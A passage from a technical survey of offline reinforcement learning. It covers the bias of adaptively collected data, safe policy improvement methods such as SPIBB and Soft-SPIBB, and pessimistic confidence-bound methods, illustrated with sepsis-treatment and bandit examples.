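Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that an action's sample average in such a log is too low on average whenever the number of times the action is chosen depends on its own results. The proof requires that better results from an action never make the learner less likely to choose it, and that when the learner chooses something else, that action's results do not affect which alternative it picks. Several common algorithms meet both conditions, including greedy selection, ε-greedy and a version of upper-confidence-bound selection, which favours actions it has tried less.

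They work through a case with two yes/no outcomes and three samples. In medical terms, suppose treatments A and B each save half of all patients. One patient gets A, one gets B, and the third gets whichever worked better, or A if there is a tie:

- If the first patient on A survives (probability 1/2), the third patient also gets A, and A's average is 0.75 in expectation.
- If the first patients on A and B both die (1/4), the third patient gets A, and its average is 0.25 in expectation.
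- If the first patient on A dies and the one on B survives (1/4), nobody gets A again, and its average stays at 0.

The expected average for A is 0.4375, below its true survival rate of 0.50, and the expected average for B is also 0.4375. In general, A's expected average is too low by ½μ_A(1 − μ_A)μ_B, where μ_A and μ_B are the true survival rates. The factor μ_A(1 − μ_A) is the variance of a single outcome under A, so the bias grows with the variability of the reward.

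Complete abandonment isn't necessary. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains if a disappointing action merely gets fewer samples. In his basic model, a learner takes k samples of an action, then h more if their average exceeds a threshold and only l more if it doesn't. For normal rewards, the final average is off by

−σ √k (h − l) e^(−c²k/2σ²) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

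where c is the threshold minus the action's true mean. Denrell uses k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, with the threshold at the true mean. The average is then too low by 0.14 when σ is 1 and by 0.71 when σ is 5.

The formula also applies to the better action in the bandit if the learner samples that action less often whenever its first two rewards average less than −1, the value of the other action. With a standard deviation of 12, the final average is too low by 1.65, which is most of the two-point gap between the actions. With a standard deviation of 1, it is too low by only 0.003, because two rewards almost never average that far below the mean. Denrell proves that the bias also occurs under a constant learning rate, like the one in Sarafian and colleagues' experiment, if the initial estimate is unbiased.

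Continued exploration slowly reduces the bias. Nie and colleagues simulated two actions with means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After 16 samples, the bias was −0.32 for greedy selection and −0.25 for ε-greedy with 10% exploration, at least as large as the gap between the two means. In long runs, the bias nearly disappeared for ε-greedy, but for greedy selection it was still −0.20 after 1,000 samples. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) also reports negative bias for Thompson sampling, which chooses actions at random according to how likely each is to be best. That result applies when data collection ends at a fixed time. If collection stops as soon as an action looks good, the bias can be positive.

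The winner's curse can still occur with adaptively collected data. As Nie and colleagues point out, the highest of several averages can be too high even though each action's average is too low in expectation over all possible logs. But adaptive collection makes some errors more of a concern than others. In the earlier eleven-action example, the behaviour policy ignored results, so a rare action could look excellent by luck. An adaptive learner would have tried that action again, and its average would have fallen toward its true value. The rare actions in an adaptive learner's log are mostly ones that gave disappointing rewards, so an offline learner should worry less about overestimating a lucky rare action and more about missing a good one that was unlucky.

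A cap does little for a good action whose logged rewards happened to be low. If the action makes up 5% of the log and its estimated reward ranks second, reroute(0.5, 1.5) reduces its probability to 2.5%. The lower limit keeps it in use, but even ranking it correctly as the best action would raise its probability only to 7.5%. Methods that penalize uncertain estimates would push the action lower still.

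Correcting the averages is difficult once the data has been collected. Nie and colleagues tested one method that draws an independent second sample at each step and another that models how the learner chose its actions. The modelling method removed most of the bias, but both require changes to how the data is collected. Inverse propensity scoring, described earlier for logs from several policies, needs only a record of the action probabilities. It removes the bias, but in their ε-greedy simulations its mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average. It also fails for purely greedy selection, which gives most actions a probability of zero. Haupt and Narayanan use a similar reweighting to make ε-greedy neutral toward risk. As an alternative, they propose starting with optimistic estimates for actions with little data. This works for a learner that can try those actions and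 correct its estimates, but with a fixed log it would bring back the false improvements that restraint is meant to prevent.

### Are the best actions usually the variable ones?

Sarafian and colleagues conjecture, without giving data, that the harder case, where the better action has the more variable reward, matters more in real problems. They reason that a big reward usually requires taking a risk, so a learner that avoids risk lowers its expected reward along with the variance.

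For yes/no outcomes, whether the better action has a more variable reward depends on how common success is. A success rate of p gives a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. Few readers click on an advertisement, so a better advertisement has a more variable reward. Raising the click rate from 1% to 2% almost doubles the variance. When most attempts succeed, the better action has a less variable reward. In the sepsis table, giving both treatments has the highest survival rate, 80%, and the lowest variance of the four options.

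Research on human learning offers indirect support. Denrell cites laboratory experiments on risk taking and a study of company executives in which the hot stove effect explains people's choices. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, notes that earlier research reached mixed conclusions about how well the effect describes decisions from experience. Even the favourable studies are mainly about whether learners avoid risky options, not whether those options would have given higher rewards.

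Highly variable rewards also occur in current AI training. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) measured how much of the variation in reward came from luck when language-model agents used tools that failed at random.

With faults injected at a rate of 25%, luck accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance at the start of training and 44% to 53% after 100 steps. Because the faults were deliberate and the measurement does not compare better actions with worse ones, it shows only that noise can be a large part of the reward.

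The conjecture often fails when mistakes can do serious harm. Overtaking on a blind bend usually saves a little time but occasionally causes a crash, so the worse action is also the more variable one. The same is true of the earlier example, an action whose reward is usually 1.2 but sometimes −100. If that action makes up 10 of 100 records and the safe alternative makes up the other 90, a greedy step lowers the average value by 0.65, while reroute(0.5, 1.5) lowers it by 0.03.

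A learner can check which case it faces by comparing the spread of the logged rewards. For normally distributed rewards, ten records are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 24%, so it is easy to tell a standard deviation of 12 from one of 1. The check fails for rare jackpots and disasters, because a log that happens to contain none of them shows no spread.

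## Keeping the old policy where counts are low

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed a limit that, unlike the reroute constraint, depends on how often the log contains each state-action pair. The user picks a threshold, N∧. If a pair appears fewer than N∧ times, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the behaviour policy. The learner can divide the remaining probability in any way among the actions that meet the threshold.

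Laroche and colleagues call the method Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB). The baseline is the old policy, and "bootstrapping" means falling back on it. This meaning is unrelated to bootstrapping in temporal-difference learning.

### One state under both variants

In the lucky run of the sepsis example, the log has 100 patients in the state, and all five given vasopressors alone survived. Two treatments fall below the threshold of N∧ = 20: vasopressors alone, with 5 records, and no treatment, with 10.

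The main variant, Πb-SPIBB, keeps the two rarely sampled actions at 5% and 10%. It gives the remaining 85% to the well-sampled action with the highest estimate, which here is giving both treatments together. The second variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, can lower the probability of a rarely sampled action but not raise it. It assigns probability to the actions in order, starting with the highest estimate. Vasopressors come first but can get only their old 5%. Giving both treatments together comes next and, because it is well sampled, gets the remaining 95%.

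| Treatment | Records | Estimated Q-value | β | Πb-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10 | 0.10 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Fluids | 60 | 0.50 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Vasopressors | 5 | 1.00 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 25 | 0.60 | 25% | 85% | 95% |
| True value | | | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.590 |

Both variants do better here than reroute(0.5, 1.5), which reached 0.510, and far better than the greedy step, which fell to 0.400. Neither variant raises the probability of the overrated treatment because five patients happened to do well on it.

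Above the threshold, though, Πb-SPIBB does not restrain the policy, and 25 records are not many. The true survival rates are 75% for fluids and 80% for both treatments, so the gap between their Q-values is only about half the standard error of the estimated gap, and the estimates rank them in the wrong order in about 30% of logs. In those logs, Πb-SPIBB would give fluids to 85% of patients, and the true value would drop to 0.455, below the doctors' 0.480.

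The choice of N∧ matters even more in the eleven-action example, where the log holds 900 records of the best action and 10 of each of the others. With N∧ = 20, Πb-SPIBB returns the behaviour policy unchanged, which has a value of 0.86. Π≤b-SPIBB drops every rare action that ranks below the common one. It averages 0.896 and cannot do worse than 0.86 in any log. With N∧ = 10, all ten rare actions have exactly enough records to meet the threshold, so both variants become the greedy step, which averages 0.64.

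### Planning over many states

When there is more than one state, SPIBB first builds a model of the environment from the log, using the observed frequency of each next state and the mean observed reward. It then alternates between computing the Q-values of its current policy in this model and improving that policy under the count rule, until the policy stops changing.

A version without a model fits Q-values to the target

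r + γ Σ_rare β(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + γ [Σ_common β(a′|s′)] max_common Q(s′,a′)

where the first sum runs over next actions below the threshold, and the second sum and the maximum run over the others. A rare action enters the target only with its old probability, so an error in its estimate adds as little to the target as it would if the learner were evaluating β.

SPIBB can also repeat its improvement step on the same log more safely than the reroute method. Each round of rerouting starts from the last policy, so the increases in an action's probability multiply. SPIBB compares every round with the original β, so a state-action pair with a count below the threshold never gets more probability than β gave it.

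### The safety theorem and its price

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy from Πb-SPIBB performs no worse than β by more than

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] √((2/N∧) log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − (estimated improvement)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max bounds the size of any return, and the last term is the model's predicted gain over β.

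The proof treats only the well-sampled actions as choices. Whatever β does with rare actions between one choice and the next becomes part of the environment. Each rare action may appear only a few times, but the log records how those stretches turn out, provided that β produced it. With N∧ samples of every choice, the square root bounds the error in the model's transition probabilities and rewards. An error of e shifts a policy's value by at most 2eV_max/(1 − γ). The values of the new policy and β can shift in opposite directions, which gives the factor of 4.

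Π≤b-SPIBB has no such theorem. Because its learner may cut rare actions, it can cut a good one that happened to look bad, and a "rare" action can still be important. For example, with N∧ = 20 and 39 visits to a state, an action with 19 records falls below the threshold, so the learner could drop it entirely even though β took it about half the time.

Nobody knows the estimated improvement before running the algorithm. Setting it to zero and solving for the threshold, as Wienhöft and colleagues do, gives

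N∧ = 32 V_max² log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)

Suppose a problem has 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, and the required margin is 0.1 with δ = 0.05. The logarithm is 25.6 and the factor in front of it is 1.28 million, so N∧ is about 33 million samples of each state-action pair the learner may change. The sepsis log of 19,418 patients would contain about 350,000 records in total if every patient had 18 decisions.

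Experiments use far smaller thresholds. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, ran SPIBB with N∧ = 10 because it gave the best compromise between average performance and safety in their tests. For the 25-state problem, N∧ = 10 gives a ζ of about 181, minus the estimated improvement. Returns there lie between −1 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 2 anyway, and the formula gives a tighter limit only once N∧ exceeds about 82,000.

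So the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the thresholds people choose. Its margin is calculated for the worst case, in which the model's error is as large as possible in every state and always in the harmful direction. Ranking two actions correctly in a single state takes far less data. If returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the means differ by 0.1, about 540 records of each action give the right order 95% of the time. The theorem does show how the loss scales. Quadrupling the threshold halves the first term, and for a fixed V_max that term grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If the log is too small for the chosen threshold, the algorithm just returns β.

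Much of the 33 million comes from the term 2^|S|, which allows for an action that might lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by changing the proof, without changing the algorithm. They rewrite an action with many possible next states as a chain of yes-or-no outcomes, whose probabilities are easier to bound. The patient either moves to the first state or doesn't, and if not, either moves to the second or doesn't, and so on. The rewritten problem has up to |S|²|A| states, but that number appears only inside a logarithm, and log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) becomes log(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

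In the example, the requirement falls from 33 million to 18 million. The reduction is larger with more states, because the old requirement grows roughly in proportion to their number. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, the old formula gives about 100 million and the new one about 21 million. Bounding each two-way split with a beta distribution lowers the requirement further, but it is still more than 10 million, and Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible in practice.

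To test the effect of the tighter bounds, they ran SPIBB with an ordinary small threshold N∧, computed the ζ it implied, and found the lower thresholds that their own bounds need for the same ζ. On a 25-state grid, SPIBB with the lowest threshold began to beat the behaviour policy with about half as much logged data as it needed with the original threshold. The gain is real, but it came from a smaller N∧, which a user tuning the threshold by hand could have tried without the new bounds. The ζ used in the comparison was too large to give a useful guarantee.

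### Safety in the worst runs

If the theorem does not justify small thresholds, the case for them rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues drew 100,000 logs for each setting, trained a policy on each log, and reported the mean score over all runs and over the worst 1%.

In a 5 × 5 grid experiment, an agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time and earns a reward for reaching the far corner. The behaviour policy scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Planning in the model without restraint improved the average score, but its worst runs were catastrophic, at times even with very large logs. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that a large log held only one or two examples of them, and the planner chose routes based on those few examples. The worst 1% of runs under Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the behaviour policy. Πb-SPIBB did slightly worse, falling below the behaviour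 policy only with a low threshold and ten recorded episodes.

The variant without a theorem was thus safer in practice. Laroche and colleagues' explanation is that the behaviour policy tends to take better-than-average actions, so dropping rare actions usually helps. When they collected the log with a random policy, which removes that tendency, Πb-SPIBB performed slightly better.

Another experiment used randomly generated problems with 50 states and behaviour policies of varying quality. When the behaviour policy was 90% of the way from random play to the optimum, every method except the two SPIBB variants failed in its worst 1% of runs. When it was only 10% of the way, unrestrained planning was safe and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. As in the two-action formulas for reroute, restraint helped when the behaviour policy was good.

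### An error budget instead of a threshold

A hard threshold treats 19 records and none alike, and 20 records like a million. Nadjahi and colleagues replace it with a budget for each state. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, accepts a new policy if

Σₐ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s,a) bounds the estimation error and shrinks as one over the square root of the pair's count. Since the count is about N_s β(a|s), each term is proportional to |π − β|/√β. This is the square root of the factor (β − π)²/β in the variance of the improvement penalty, so the budget limits the very quantity that makes a change to a rare action risky.

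In the sepsis state, suppose e is 1/√n and the budget is 0.1. Raising the probability of vasopressors by ten percentage points then takes 0.045 from the budget, and the same rise for fluids takes 0.013. With the lucky log, the best policy within the budget gives fluids alone to 56% of patients, vasopressors alone to 19% and both to 25%, leaving no one untreated. Its true value is 0.506. SPIBB's threshold would have kept vasopressors at 5%, so the softer rule takes a risk here that SPIBB doesn't allow. In return, the softer rule loosens gradually as counts grow. With about 800 patients in the same proportions, the budget would allow giving every patient both treatments.

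Nadjahi and colleagues prove two bounds. The first covers policies that also meet the advantage condition, Σₐ π(a|s)A(s,a) ≥ 0, in every state of the estimated model. Such a policy loses at most εV_max/(1 − γ). For the 25-state problem and a margin of 0.1, this lets a learner shift 10% of the probability between two equally sampled actions once the log has about 26,500 records of each. Switching completely from one to the other requires 2.65 million records of each.

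The second bound covers policies found by repeated planning. It needs the extra assumption that the average error bound at the next state is at most κ times the error bound for the current pair, where κ is less than 1/γ (about 1.05 for γ = 0.95). This assumption is easy to violate. Suppose doctors gave one treatment 100 times, it always led to the same new state, and patients reached that state no other way. If doctors then split those patients evenly among four treatments, each treatment has 25 records and an error bound twice as large. Wienhöft and colleagues report that the assumption rarely holds, citing *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* by Scholl and others (2022).

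The objection does not apply to the first bound, which does not use the assumption. A learner can therefore keep a guarantee by making a single improvement step, or by accepting only policies that meet the advantage condition. Nadjahi and colleagues tested the single-step version and found that it was no safer in practice than repeated planning, and that it fell short of the best policy on large logs.

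In random 50-state problems with a strong behaviour policy, Soft-SPIBB beat both SPIBB variants on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It became slightly unsafe only with the strongest behaviour policy and fewer than 20 episodes. However, the test favoured methods that depart further from the behaviour policy. After setting that policy, Nadjahi and colleagues added a second, easier goal to each problem to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative.

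### When nobody wrote the old policy down

Falling back on the old policy β requires knowing its action probabilities, which hospital records, for example, do not contain. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020), Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes instead use how often each action was taken in each state in the log. If several people's decisions were logged, these frequencies give their average policy.

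If an action is absent from a visited state's records, Πb-SPIBB keeps the action's old probability when β is known, but sets that probability to zero when β is estimated.

Simão and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a margin ζ and risk δ keeps a guarantee against the true β, with a risk of δ + 2δ′ and the larger margin

ζ + [2R_max/(1 − γ)] √((3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N))

where R_max is the largest reward and N is the number of recorded episodes. The proof adds two gaps, one between the new policy and the estimated β, and one between the estimated β and the true one. For the first gap, it treats the estimate as though it had generated the log. That step is informal, since the original theorem concerns a policy fixed before anyone collects the data, and the estimate depends on the data.

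The added margin is also large. In the 25-state problem with R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, it is about 16 with 1,000 episodes, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 25 million episodes.

Experimental findings conflict on how much estimating β hurts performance. Simão and colleagues report little loss compared with a known β, both in finite problems and in one with continuous states. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB's worst runs became clearly worse with an estimated β. They used a 10 × 10 grid and an expert that acts perfectly except in a few states, where it picks the worst action 90% of the time. Each team was testing its own proposal, and the problems differed, so the general effect of estimating β remains unclear.

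When the recorded state omits something relevant, a learner can try to recover it from the recent history, but then it must count histories instead of states. With 25 possible observations and 4 actions, each extra step of history multiplies the number of possible histories by 100, and almost every count falls below any useful threshold. Wienhöft and colleagues mention that Simão and others (2023) extended safe policy improvement to partially observed problems.

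### Handing the decision back

Sharma and colleagues' algorithm, Decision-Point RL, avoids estimating β by leaving some decisions to the old policy. In each state, it looks for actions that have at least N∧ examples in the log and an estimated Q-value at least as high as the estimated value of the state under β. If any action meets both conditions, the state is a "decision point" and the new policy picks from those actions. Otherwise, the program returns "defer", and the doctor or the old software acts as before.

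In the sepsis state with N∧ = 20 and the lucky log, the estimated state value is 0.51. Fluids have enough records, but their estimated value is only 0.50, so they don't qualify. Giving both treatments together meets the record threshold and has an estimate above 0.51, so the program recommends it for every patient, for a true value of 0.60. SPIBB kept leaving some patients untreated because there were too few records to show that this was worse. Decision-Point RL doesn't need evidence against the alternatives once it has found one well-supported action that beats the average.

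For problems with a finite number of states, the algorithm plans from one decision point to the next. It uses the log to estimate how long it takes to reach the next decision point, how much reward accrues on the way, and which decision point that will be. The states in between need not be well sampled. Suppose the log contains an action 400 times, and the action leads to 100 different states four times each. None of those states has enough data to support a change from what doctors do there. But the 400 returns give a good estimate of the action's value when doctors make the later decisions, so the algorithm can recommend the action and then defer to the doctors.

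Each recommended action has a non-negative estimated advantage over β, so the advantage condition holds for the estimates, and only their errors can cause a loss. Sharma and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

[V_max/(1 − γ)] √(log(C/δ)/N∧)

where C is the number of pairs that meet the threshold. For the 25-state problem, even if all 100 pairs meet it, a margin of 0.1 requires about 304,000 samples per pair, roughly a hundredth of SPIBB's requirement. The bound needs no model of transitions, and pairs with few records do not enter it. With N∧ = 50 it still permits a loss of 7.8, more than any policy could lose.

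The largest test used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Patient states are continuous, so the algorithm counts records of the same action within a fixed distance of the current state and averages their returns. It makes only one improvement step over β. With N∧ = 50, it deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time and was the only method compared whose estimated value exceeded theirs, though that estimate was calculated from the log without testing the policy on patients. Because it changes so few decisions, the policy has little opportunity to help or harm patients, but a doctor can review every change it proposes.

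On Atari games, Sharma and colleagues trained the algorithm on 100,000 samples from an expert that took the worst action half the time, and it consistently learned good policies. The expert's frequent, systematic mistakes suit a method that searches for improvements well supported by the data.

### Counts compared with ratios

The two-action problem shows the benefits and limits of adding a count threshold to a ratio cap. The means are again −1 and 1, both standard deviations are 5, and the rarer action makes up 10% of the log. The threshold is 20, and the table gives the average change in value from one improvement step.

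| Records | The rarer action is | Greedy step | Reroute(0.5, 1.5) | Πb-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Worse | −0.03 | +0.08 | 0 | +0.18 |
| 100 | Better | +1.57 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | Worse | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 1,000 | Better | +1.80 | +0.10 | +1.80 | +1.80 |

With 1,000 records, both SPIBB variants make the full switch, while reroute stays at its cap however clear the evidence is. With 100 records, Πb-SPIBB changes nothing, because it can move probability only between well-sampled actions and there is only one. Reroute still gives a small gain. The second row also shows why Π≤b-SPIBB has no safety theorem, because there it can discard the better action but can't make it more likely.

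The threshold does not account for noise in the rewards. With 200 records, the rarer action has about 20 and the learner is free to choose it. If it is the worse action and both actions' rewards have a standard deviation of 5, the average gain is 0.11. If the standard deviation is 12 for the rarer action and 1 for the common one, the same 20 records bring an average loss of 0.26. A ratio cap limits the damage in both cases. A user who knows that rewards are noisy can raise N∧, but the threshold is the same for all pairs, so the learner then also needs more records before it can freely choose actions with steady rewards.

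Counting also requires states to recur. Hardly any two of the sepsis patients share exactly the same measurements, so without grouping, nearly every count is one or zero. With the 25 doses, sorting the patients' conditions into 750 groups would give 18,750 pairs of group and dose, with fewer than 19 records per pair on average.

Laroche and colleagues therefore used a "pseudo-count" for a simulated helicopter with continuous position and velocity. Each record of the same action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance exceeds 1. Three records at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 count as 1.3. With logs of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, a neural network trained without the count constraint did worse than the behaviour policy on average. With a threshold of 1 or more it did better on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also did better in the worst 10% of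 runs. Soft-SPIBB improved on both the average and worst-10% results in the same task and was less sensitive to its setting.

Vital signs have no natural distance, unlike a helicopter's position and velocity. If a change of units doubled every distance in the example, the pseudo-count would fall from 1.3 to 0.6, and the program might switch from acting to copying. Both the pseudo-count and the neighbour count of Sharma and colleagues also treat different actions as unrelated, so neither works for a continuous action such as a steering angle. A ratio cap needs only the probabilities, or densities, that the two policies give to an action, so a learner can apply it even where no state or action repeats, if it can estimate β well enough.

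## Lowering value estimates in proportion to their uncertainty

Under **pessimism**, the learner lowers each Q-value by an amount that grows with its uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest adjusted value. Unlike Reroute and SPIBB, this method does not limit how far the new policy may move from the old one.

### Choosing by the lower bound

In a single state s, the learner averages the logged returns for each action a to get Q̂(s,a). It then computes a width w(a) such that the true Q-value probably lies within w(a) of this average, and takes the action with the highest lower confidence bound, Q̂(s,a) − w(a).

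In the sepsis example, returns lie between −1 and 1. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives w = √(2 log(8/δ)/n) for a treatment with n records, where the 8 allows for four treatments and errors in two directions. With δ = 0.05, w is about 3.19/√n, and all four true values lie within their widths in at least 95% of logs. In the log where all five patients on vasopressors alone survived, the bounds are:

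| Treatment | Records | Average | Width | Lower bound | True Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10 | 0.10 | 1.01 | −0.91 | 0.10 |
| Fluids | 60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Vasopressors | 5 | 1.00 | 1.42 | −0.42 | 0.40 |
| Both | 25 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.60 |

Vasopressors have the highest average but only the third-highest lower bound. Fluids have the highest lower bound, so the learner gives them to everyone. This policy has a true value of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the greedy step and 0.48 for the doctors. The best option is to give both treatments, but the learner doesn't choose it because it has fewer than half as many records as fluids. If the log grew in the same proportions and the averages equalled the true values, giving both would have the highest lower bound once the log reached about 510 patients.

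The benefit is larger in the eleven-action example. With a width of two standard errors, the learner abandons the best action in about 1.2% of logs, whereas a greedy step abandons it in 66%. The learner's average value is 0.895, compared with 0.64 for the greedy step and 0.86 for the behaviour policy.

### Which actions the log must cover

Let c be the action the learner chooses and a* the best one. If every true value lies within its width, then

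Q(c) ≥ Q̂(c) − w(c) ≥ Q̂(a*) − w(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2w(a*)

The middle step holds because c has the highest lower bound, and the outer two follow from the widths. The loss is therefore at most twice the width of the *best* action, however poorly the log covers the others. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this inequality as a folklore result. For a greedy learner, the same reasoning gives a limit of w(a*) + w(c), where c may be any action whose average is high by chance. In the eleven-action example, the limits are 0.13 for pessimism and 0.70 for the greedy learner.

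The same argument works with any policy, including β, in place of the best action, and the loss relative to that policy is at most twice its average width. For the doctors in the sepsis example, this bound is 1.16, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to the margin of 0.02 used earlier would take about 334,000 patients in that one state. Pessimism is designed to do nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers well, and it provides safe policy improvement only when the log also covers β's actions well enough.

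Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by

C* = max over (s,a) of d^π*(s,a) / d^β(s,a)

where π* is the best policy and d is the share of visits that a policy makes to a state-action pair. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that C* can be finite even if the log never contains most actions, provided that it contains those of π*. Many earlier analyses took the largest ratio over all policies. In the eleven-action example, C* is 1/0.9, or 1.11, while the older measure is 100. The loss limits grow with √(C/N), where C is the chosen measure. With 1,000 records, √(C/N) is 0.033 for C* and 0.316 for the older measure, which are the standard errors of the common action and a rare one.

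For problems with S ≥ 2 states and one decision in each, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that pessimism's loss is at most about √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, ignoring constants and logarithms, and that no algorithm has a better worst case. With 100 states and 10,000 records, this bound is 0.11 when C* is 2 and 0.02 when C* is 1.01. The bound is therefore much smaller when the log comes from a near-expert, and the algorithm doesn't need that information in advance. With a single state, pessimism is not optimal in this sense, because taking the most common action does better when C* is below 2.

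Even when the data only need to cover one policy, coverage can shrink quickly over a sequence of decisions. Suppose only the best action leads to the states that the best policy needs next. If β takes that action 90% of the time, 15% of its episodes stay on the best policy's path for 18 decisions, and C* is 6.7. If β takes it half the time, C* is about 262,000.

### Penalties over a sequence of decisions

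Jin and colleagues extend pessimism to sequences of decisions with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision. At each step, it estimates each action's reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty for the estimate's uncertainty, and passes the highest result back to the step before. Many online algorithms instead add a similar term to encourage exploration.

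The width must be at least as large as the error in this one-step estimate. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an uncertainty quantifier as a function whose widths meet this condition for every state and action at once, with a chosen probability. When they do, the loss is at most twice the sum of the widths along the best policy's path. For example, if the width is 0.02 at each of 18 decisions, the loss is at most 0.72.

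Lowering the estimates also changes the values passed back to earlier states. From the eleven-action state, a pessimistic learner usually passes back about 0.83 instead of the greedy learner's 1.02. The pessimistic value modestly underestimates the true 0.90 and comes from the action with 900 records.

Jin and colleagues assume only that the logged rewards and next states come from the environment in which the policy will run. The people or programs that chose the logged actions may have adapted their choices to earlier results, provided that the widths allow for this. Nie and colleagues showed that such adaptation can bias the sample averages, but a valid width already covers that error.

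No penalty can make up for missing data about a good action. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, give the example of a clumsy doctor who always uses the same treatment. Their version of the algorithm treats every unseen state-action pair as leading to a dead end with no further reward. This adds a loss equal to the probability, summed over the steps, that the best policy would already have entered the dead end. The loss does not shrink as the log grows. The approach also assumes rewards between 0 and 1. With the sepsis rewards of −1 and +1, a dead end worth zero would be worth the same as a 50% chance of survival, so a user would first have to rescale the rewards.

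### Widths from the range and widths from the variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the reward, so it gives the same width to a steady action and a noisy one with equal counts. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well. For rewards with standard deviation σ and range R, it gives a width of

σ√(2L/n) + RL/(3n), with L = log(1/δ)

Suppose rewards can range from 0 to 100 but have a standard deviation of only 5, and δ is 0.01. With 1,000 records, Hoeffding's width is 4.8 and Bernstein's is 0.63. With ten records, the widths are 48 and 20, and the term containing R contributes three-quarters of the 20.

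That range term is essential when the learner has to estimate the variance from the log. All five sepsis patients on vasopressors survived, so the estimated variance is zero. A width based on the variance alone would also be zero, and the learner would give vasopressors to everyone. The range term also protects against an action that usually gives a reward of 1.2 but occasionally gives −100, because the term stays large even if the log contains no −100 rewards.

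Yin and Wang's algorithm, Adaptive Pessimistic Value Iteration, subtracts

2√(Var × ι/n) + 14Hι/n

where H is the number of decisions, n counts the records of the pair at that step, ι is log(H|S||A|/δ), and Var is the estimated variance of the reward plus the next state's value. With 18 decisions, 750 states, 25 actions and δ = 0.05, the range term stays above 1 until a pair has about 4,000 records at that step. The grouped sepsis data had fewer than 19 per pair over all steps combined. As with SPIBB, a usable setting would have to be far smaller than the one in the proof.

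The theory is more useful for showing what makes a problem hard. Apart from constants, logarithms and a remainder that shrinks as 1/n, Yin and Wang limit the loss to

Σₕ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ dₕ^π*(s,a) √( Var(r + V*ₕ₊₁) / (n dₕ^β(s,a)) )

where n is now the number of logged episodes and V*ₕ₊₁ is the next state's value under the best policy. Each step on the best policy's path contributes the square root of its variance divided by its coverage. Quadrupling the variance does as much harm as cutting the coverage to a quarter. For a single decision the expression becomes σ/√(nβ(a*)), the standard error of the best action's average.

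In a deterministic environment every variance is zero, so only the remainder is left and the loss shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Monte Carlo returns still vary in such an environment, so estimates based on them do not have this advantage. Using the actual variances also reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of about H, or 18 in the sepsis example. The variances along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H² when each reward is at most 1, whereas a range-based width allows for a variance of H² at every step.

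Yin and Wang call their upper limit on the loss nearly optimal for each individual problem. Their lower limit has the same form but is smaller by a factor of √(H/d_min), where d_min is the smallest positive share of visits in the log. For H = 18 and d_min = 0.01, this factor is about 42, which is large for a limit described as nearly optimal, although a separate result does match in the worst case. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, still presents variance-based widths as the better choice and describes range-based widths as "overly pessimistic".

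Shi and colleagues obtained similar results for Q-learning, which updates its estimates record by record without building a model. Their basic pessimistic version needs a number of records proportional to H⁶|S|C*/ε² to come within ε of the best policy. A version that reduces the variance of the updates needs a number proportional to H⁴|S|C*/ε² for small ε, which matches the known lower limit. With 18 decisions (H = 18), the first expression is 324 times the second.

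### Giving noisy records less weight

*Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (Yin, Duan and colleagues, 2022) describes each state-action pair with d known features, φ(s,a), and assumes that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them, so states don't need to recur. If some features encode the fluid level and others the vasopressor level, records of other doses can contribute to the estimate for a rare combination.

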